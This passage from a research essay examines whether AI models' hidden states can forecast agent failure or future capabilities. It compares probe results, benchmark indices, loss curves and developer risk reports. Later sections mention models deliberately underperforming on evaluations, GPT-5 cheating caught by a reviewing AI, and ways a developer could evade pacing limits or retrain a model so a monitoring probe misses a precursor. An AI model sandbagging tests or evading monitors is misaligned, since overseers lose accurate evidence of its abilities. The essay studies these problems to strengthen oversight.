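Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used early hidden states from both models' Verified runs to try to predict whether each run would fail. They read the states at four layers after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, and compared attempts at the same task. This required tasks with both successes and failures, which left 142 for Laguna and 174 for Qwen3.6.

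The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. After correction for the number of tests, one combination of turn and layer remained significant for Qwen3.6, with a score of 0.551, and none remained significant for Laguna. The method works, since a feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000. With 142 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect a Laguna score of about 0.554 or higher, so it rules out a strong early signal but not a weak one. The researchers excluded Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory, so the result may not hold for its longest runs.

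Probes on the hidden states could also identify the code repository almost perfectly and predict the length of the text very well. On Laguna, a classifier that used only the current length and the number of turns had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best hidden-state probe, but it scored 0.50 within tasks.

Signs of failure become clearer as a run goes on. In a separate collection of coding runs by Llama models, the within-task AUROC of predictors based on visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In another collection, covering 17 models, such predictors worked less well for more capable models, with a rank correlation of −0.66 between capability and within-task AUROC. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is only an association, because the models differ in more than capability, and it concerns visible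 behaviour rather than hidden states. It is still a bad sign for monitoring, because developers most need warnings about their strongest models.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, are more optimistic. Their probes predict from the first round whether an agent will fail at a text-based crafting game or an online shopping task. In the best case, stopping the runs that the probes predicted would fail saved 60% of the generated tokens, while about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded were left to finish. But the crafting results pool 100 tasks with eight attempts each, so the probes may be detecting which tasks are hard rather than which attempts will fail. The agents were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so their failures may be unusually easy to predict.

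Saving tokens is also easier than solving more tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed Laguna's recorded runs under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to attempt worked much better. With 2 million tokens, a policy that chose among Qwen3.6's tasks using the other model's success rates solved 162, compared with 53 for a policy that took the tasks in turn. A probe that detects only difficulty could therefore be useful to a developer, even though it can't warn that a particular run is going wrong.

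### The same confound in reasoning

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, had already found this issue in models that solve maths problems step by step. David had earlier reported that a probe on the first four tokens of a solution could predict whether the answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. David's data had only one attempt per problem, so attempts at the same problem couldn't be compared, and the score alone couldn't show whether the probe was detecting the problem's difficulty or the course of the attempt. Separating the two would have required checking whether adding the probe to a predictor that used only the question improved its predictions.

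Bulut rebuilt the probe using public data in which a 7-billion-parameter model attempted each of 128 problems 256 times. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original. The same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, and it stayed at chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16. The probe seems to have detected information about the question that faded as the model wrote.

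A predictor can do even better without reading the attempt or the model's hidden states. Bulut took 192,315 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and scored each one by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This gave a pooled AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported in earlier studies of hidden-state probes.

For three of the 22 problems, a probe fitted to that problem alone did separate successful attempts from failed ones at the fourth token, with scores of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these problems, the failed solutions were a sixth to a quarter as long as the successful ones, apparently because the model answered without reasoning first. Such failures were rare, and the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

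### What the reanalysis refutes

The results on Laguna and Qwen3.6 refute only the claim that hidden states from the first ten turns strongly indicate which attempt at a task will fail. They don't directly test the programming horizon. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome of a run, while Silva and colleagues used hidden states from throughout the part of the run they kept to predict properties of the program a set number of steps later. An agent's hidden states could predict what its next edit will do without predicting whether it will eventually finish the task.

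The reanalysis makes the horizon claim much weaker on Verified. For Laguna's early probes, the pooled AUROC exceeded the within-task AUROC by 0.107. On the same benchmark, the look-ahead probe beats chance by only about 0.05 at 25 steps and 0.02 at 50. The probes predict different targets, but differences in task difficulty could easily account for margins that small.

The results on Pro are harder to dismiss because the scores are higher, at 0.65 and 0.60. The reanalysis didn't include Pro, whose tasks span several languages and probably vary more in difficulty. That variation would raise pooled scores, but nobody has measured by how much. Nobody has tested the scores for the current program within tasks either. An agent that has just run some tests presumably has some information about whether its code works, so part of that signal is probably real.

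### An experiment that would decide it

Silva and colleagues attempted most tasks ten times and saved every version of the program, so their data already allow most of a decisive test. The test would compare pairs of attempts at the same task by the same model. At step 20, both programs fail the task's tests and both agents have made the same number of edits. Both agents edit again before step 45, when one program passes and the other still fails. If the hidden states at step 20 contain information about those later edits, a probe fitted on other tasks should give the attempt that later passes a higher score more often than chance.

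Comparing many such pairs at each distance would give a within-task version of the decay curve. The probe couldn't score well by picking up on task difficulty, the current label or the number of edits, because the pairs are matched on all three. If the score stayed above 0.5 at 25 steps, the probe would be predicting edits that far ahead. A fall to chance would mean that the original curve mostly reflected persistence and difficulty.

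A probe fitted to pooled data may learn task difficulty and miss a fainter signal from the run itself, so the researchers should subtract each task's average hidden state before fitting. Bulut did this in a follow-up test, and it raised the within-problem score to 0.556 at token 32. The researchers should also match attempts by step number rather than by the fraction of the run completed, because the fraction reveals how long the run will last. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one published monitor scored 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run but 0.57 at a fixed turn with about as much of the run visible.

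The third detail is a baseline classifier that predicts later edits from the transcript alone. Agents often write down what they intend to do, so a hidden state taken after "I'll rewrite the parser next" should contain that plan. If the baseline predicted edits as well as a classifier using hidden states, a developer could read the transcript instead.

The test would also need a lot of data. On Laguna, the reanalysis could detect within-task scores of about 0.554, which is roughly the pooled score at 25 steps on Verified. Matching the pairs so closely would also discard many of them. Pro is the better place to start because it has more tasks and a stronger pooled signal.

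A positive result wouldn't show whether the agent uses the information, a limit of their probes that Silva and colleagues acknowledge. To find out, researchers would have to change the hidden state at step 20 and check whether the later edit changes. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, tried something similar with a Llama-2-7B agent that carries out simulated science experiments. They added a direction associated with success at the third step, and accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 6.8% from a standard form of further training. The gain is too small to show that the agent relies on that direction.

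### Signals before an agent uses its memory

Hidden states may predict what an agent needs next better than how its run will end. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied two such needs in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*. On long tasks, an agent may need to compress its history because the text has grown too long or repetitive, or to recall something that is no longer in the active text. The researchers used a language model to label 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs, then tested whether probes could predict the labels from the hidden state just before the agent acted.

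| What the classifier sees | Compression | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Length, number of turns and last tool used | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Hidden state | 0.831 | 0.765 |

Length explains most of the signal for compression, as expected, but very little of the signal for recall. However, most of the recall signal was available before the run began, which makes it weaker evidence of an internal signal. A probe scored 0.717 for recall when the model had read only its instructions and the task description, compared with 0.780 when it had read the full history. More than three-quarters of the advantage over chance was therefore present at the start, probably because some questions need more recall than others. For compression, the task description alone gave only 0.604, so most of that signal must come from the run. These scores pool different questions, and comparing decision points within the same question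 would give a clearer answer.

The labels also record what an annotator thought the agent needed rather than what the agent later did. Wang and colleagues turned the compression probe into a working tool that cut token use by 73% on 260 tasks with almost no change in the average score. The tool read hidden states from a separate 9-billion-parameter model that followed the transcript while another model acted, so the signal can't depend on plans in the acting model that don't appear in the transcript.

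### Following the horizon through training

Like the length of a Sokoban agent's plans, a confirmed horizon would help forecast a capability only if it grew across checkpoints or models before they began to complete longer tasks. If the within-task horizon grew from 5 steps to 20 while the success rate on long tasks stayed flat, and the success rate then rose, the horizon would be a progress measure for agentic work. Developers could then compare its lead time with that of a forecast based on METR's time horizons.

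Within-task scores are hardest to obtain early in training, when a warning would be most valuable, because they require tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If an early checkpoint solves a task 1% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure in ten attempts is only about 10%, compared with 99.8% for a checkpoint that solves it half the time. Partial correctness and regression would be better targets early on, because they can vary between attempts that all fail.

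Pooled scores avoid this shortage but could mislead a developer comparing models. Qwen3.6's probes for full correctness beat Laguna's by about 0.10. This gap could reflect differences in task difficulty rather than Qwen3.6 keeping better track of its programs, because Qwen3.6 also had fewer Verified tasks with mixed outcomes (34.8% against 40.6%). When tasks divide more cleanly into those a model solves and those it doesn't, a probe that detects difficulty gets a higher pooled score. The pooled score could therefore rise from one model generation to the next without any change in look-ahead. The within-task score for final outcomes could fall as models improve, if the pattern across the 17 models also holds for hidden states.

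Researchers could make checkpoints comparable by having them all read the same transcripts. They would record a strong agent's runs once, feed them to each checkpoint and probe for properties of the strong agent's later programs. Every checkpoint would then have the same labels, as with the known best lines in chess puzzles, and even a checkpoint that can't solve any of the tasks would get a score. However, this would measure how well a checkpoint anticipates another agent's edits rather than how well it plans its own.

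The horizon would also have to outperform partial correctness, a simple behavioural measure that Silva and colleagues already computed for every edit. Partial correctness can improve while full correctness stays at zero, so a developer could see progress without probes by plotting the share of runs that fix at least one failing test.

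## What frontier developers use now and what internal warnings would require

Frontier developers already forecast their own progress. The forecasts that became public in late 2026 drew on benchmark scores, training loss and estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Developers can compute all of these without examining a model's internal representations.

### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and has revised it many times since. One threshold in the current version concerns AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is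 a plausible cause of the acceleration. Because expecting the acceleration is enough, the company can give a warning before it happens.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (a report on the model's testing) had put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the statement to investors concerned where the company's research is heading.

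For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

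That range is too wide to show when the rate passed two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Measuring a change in a growth rate takes months of data, so a warning based on that measurement will tend to come late.

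An internal signal would not have settled this dispute. The speed of a company's research depends on its staff, its computing power and how it uses its models, none of which is in a network's activations. At best, a signal could have forecast one factor, such as whether the next model could run long experiments without help.

Anthropic does make more specific forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's summary of the data METR received, and that summary includes forecasts of a future model's metrics. To score them as Howe scored alarms, an outsider would need the forecasts, their dates and the results.

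### Indices and loss curves

Google DeepMind also tracks its progress with an internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. Extrapolating such an index has the same weakness as extrapolating METR's time horizons.

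Pretraining loss is available earlier than an index score, since a developer can compute it at every checkpoint. In November OpenAI published this loss for 13 models, measured on the same held-out data from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone who extrapolated the first line would have badly underestimated the models that followed.

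Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what the model later learns from reinforcement learning, which can make a large difference. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reports Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked them in the wrong order.

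This gap matters a lot for long-horizon work because developers train agents on long tasks mainly through reinforcement learning. An internal signal that gave advance warning during that stage would provide information that loss can't. But the internal forecasts of when a capability would appear, from work on grokking and induction heads, all come from networks trained in a single stage, so they provide no evidence that such a signal exists.

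### Reading the current model and forecasting the next

None of the measures described above forecasts a capability from hidden states. Developers may have such forecasts and keep them private. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders can't tell whether any of it came from a model's internals.

The safety uses that Barez and colleagues survey include editing a model's knowledge, steering it and monitoring it, all of which apply to a model that already exists. They could still improve forecasts indirectly by helping developers judge whether a test result is genuine. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms in them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an equivalent check on GPT-5, in which another AI reviewed the model's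 written reasoning. The check helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately, and also caught many cases of cheating.

A probe that detected when a model was holding back would be useful for the same purpose and wouldn't need any lead time. It would only have to be right about the model being tested. Forecasting a capability is much harder because it has at least five further requirements.

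### A known precursor

Howe could forecast induction because researchers already knew which attention head to watch. For long-horizon work, researchers have only candidates for what to watch, such as the weights that suppress rival routes in the Sokoban network, or the rhyme information that Gemma-3 27B moves to the line break. Nobody has used either to predict when a model would start completing longer tasks.

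Because researchers normally find a precursor by studying a finished model that already has the ability, they can't warn of an ability that no model has yet. They could still warn of longer versions of an existing ability. If a developer's latest model can work alone for a day, the developer could study the internal structure that keeps it on track, then watch for that structure to strengthen in a successor that might work for a week. This method would fail if week-long work depended on a different mechanism, and the change from writing "an" to rhyming in the Qwen-3 models suggests that this could easily happen.

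Internal warnings would mostly require researchers' time, and it is hard to estimate how much. Four years passed between Olsson and colleagues' paper on induction heads and Howe's forecasts, even though the mechanism needs only two attention heads.

### Checkpoints close together

Public checkpoint collections are too sparse for this work, but a developer could save enough checkpoints quite cheaply. In Howe's experiments, the ability appeared after about 1.19 times as much training as the alarm did. If checkpoints are saved only each time training doubles, like Pythia's early ones, both events will often fall between the same two checkpoints.

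Suppose a developer instead saves a checkpoint each time the number of training steps has grown by 5%. Going from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000 then takes about 142 checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, each checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes, so all of them take up 284 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost about $5,700 a month, which is very little compared with the cost of training.

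Measuring an attention score at each checkpoint requires only a few short texts, whereas measuring the local learning coefficient takes far more computation. Developers would also have to save checkpoints throughout reinforcement learning, starting before they know which signal they will want, because deleted checkpoints can't be recovered.

### Blocked runs for a model that trains once

Howe says another obstacle is the lack of blocked runs, since a frontier developer trains its model only once. Howe thinks the method could work at any scale in principle, and that a library of blocked runs is the most practical thing developers could take from the research. Howe's 118 language-model runs, blocked and unblocked, needed only one RTX 3080, a gaming graphics card.

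No developer has published what the equivalent would cost at frontier scale, so the following is a rough estimate. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. Keeping the upper limit on the false-alarm rate below 5% requires 59 blocked runs without an alarm.

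| Size of each blocked run | Cost of one run | Cost of 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the final run | $0.14 million | $8 million |
| 1% | $1.4 million | $82 million |
| Full size | $139 million | $8.2 billion |

The option that needs the least compute is feasible but may be uninformative. A budget of 0.1% is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.4 trillion tokens. If a model of that size doesn't learn to work on a project for days even without a block, the lack of a warning on the blocked version is only weak evidence that the monitor works.

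Planning is also harder to block than induction, which Howe blocked by removing repeated passages, because models might learn to plan from almost any text. A developer could instead intervene in reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has thousands of separate training environments, by leaving out the environments with long tasks. All the blocked runs could then start from one pretrained model, so the developer would pretrain only once.

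A base model shared across runs to get that saving may already have most of the necessary skills, as Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments suggest, and the block would then be incomplete. The runs also wouldn't be independent, so 59 of them would no longer support the 5% limit. Some runs would need to include conditions likely to cause false alarms, like the language that set off Howe's simple alarm every time.

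### Recalibration after each change of recipe

A monitor that works on one model may fail on the next if the developer has changed the training recipe, as happened to Howe's best grokking forecaster. Howe recommends retesting a monitor after any change that could alter how quickly the ability emerges.

A frontier company would probably have to recalibrate for every generation of models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and those same changes invalidate a calibration. Repeating Howe's original set of 30 ordinary and 15 blocked runs, each at 0.1% of the final run, would cost about $6 million per recipe under the same assumptions. The company would also have to predict the large run's behavior from the small ones, and nobody has tested whether this works for internal precursors.

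Developers could recalibrate with less work by choosing signals tied to the mechanism, like the structure probe for grokking. But choosing such a signal requires a detailed understanding of the mechanism, so they would need to do more research on the precursor first.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access an outside evaluator can currently get. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the redaction mattered to a conclusion, but not what the evidence was. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could speed up its competitors.

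Internal signals would worsen this conflict because computing them requires a model's weights or activations, and publishing them could reveal the number and size of its layers. An evaluator working on the developer's own machines could avoid some of these problems by publishing only the alarm rule, the time of each alarm and the later test results. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It proposes measuring AI's share of research work, oversight of agents and the use of compute, but not hidden states.

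Outsiders also need to know that a forecast was made before the result. Howe put each prediction in a public, time-stamped record before the data existed. A company could keep its forecast private at first by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, then releasing the text later. This takes almost no effort, but an evaluator would have to check that the company didn't file several forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

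If an alarm has consequences, developers also have an incentive to avoid setting it off. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how a company could evade a limit on loss. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. They expect auditors to catch a trick this crude, but think that catching subtler ones would require people to read the training code and data. A company could similarly train a model so that a known probe no longer detects the precursor, and an auditor who saw only the probe's scores would not notice.

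### Better signals or better tests

One reason to invest in internal signals is that behavioural evidence is getting weaker. The best models have nearly reached the ceiling of METR's task suite, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says that many other benchmarks have become obsolete. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a survey of how employees used the model provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was so small. METR also asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

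A stronger reason to use internal methods is that a model may deliberately underperform. A harder test doesn't help if the model fails it on purpose, and reviewing written reasoning works only while that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. The forgotten chess puzzles show that a network can represent a correct line of play and still choose another move. However, activation steering failed to recover abilities that researchers had trained language models to hide, so there isn't yet much reason to trust internal methods on this problem either.

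The main arguments for behavioural tests are that they cost less and measure the capability directly. If four skilled professionals attempted each of 100 new 40-hour tasks at $100 an hour each, their time would cost $1.6 million, a fifth of the price of the cheapest set of blocked runs. The tasks would measure long-horizon work itself, require no known precursor, and remain usable after a change of training recipe. Developers could also get some advance notice by scoring partial progress and fine-tuning models before testing. Barez and colleagues, who favour research on network internals, say it isn't clear that current methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

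New tasks won't solve the problem for long, though. If the time horizon doubles every four months, raising a suite's ceiling from 16 hours to 40 keeps it useful for only a little over five more months. The professionals also need at least a working week for each attempt, and longer tasks would take longer to prepare.

A developer can fund this work in stages. Saving closely spaced checkpoints and time-stamping forecasts cost very little and would also be useful for behavioural forecasts. Blocked runs at larger scale make sense only after a candidate precursor has passed a trap test in small models, and no candidate for long-horizon work has done so.
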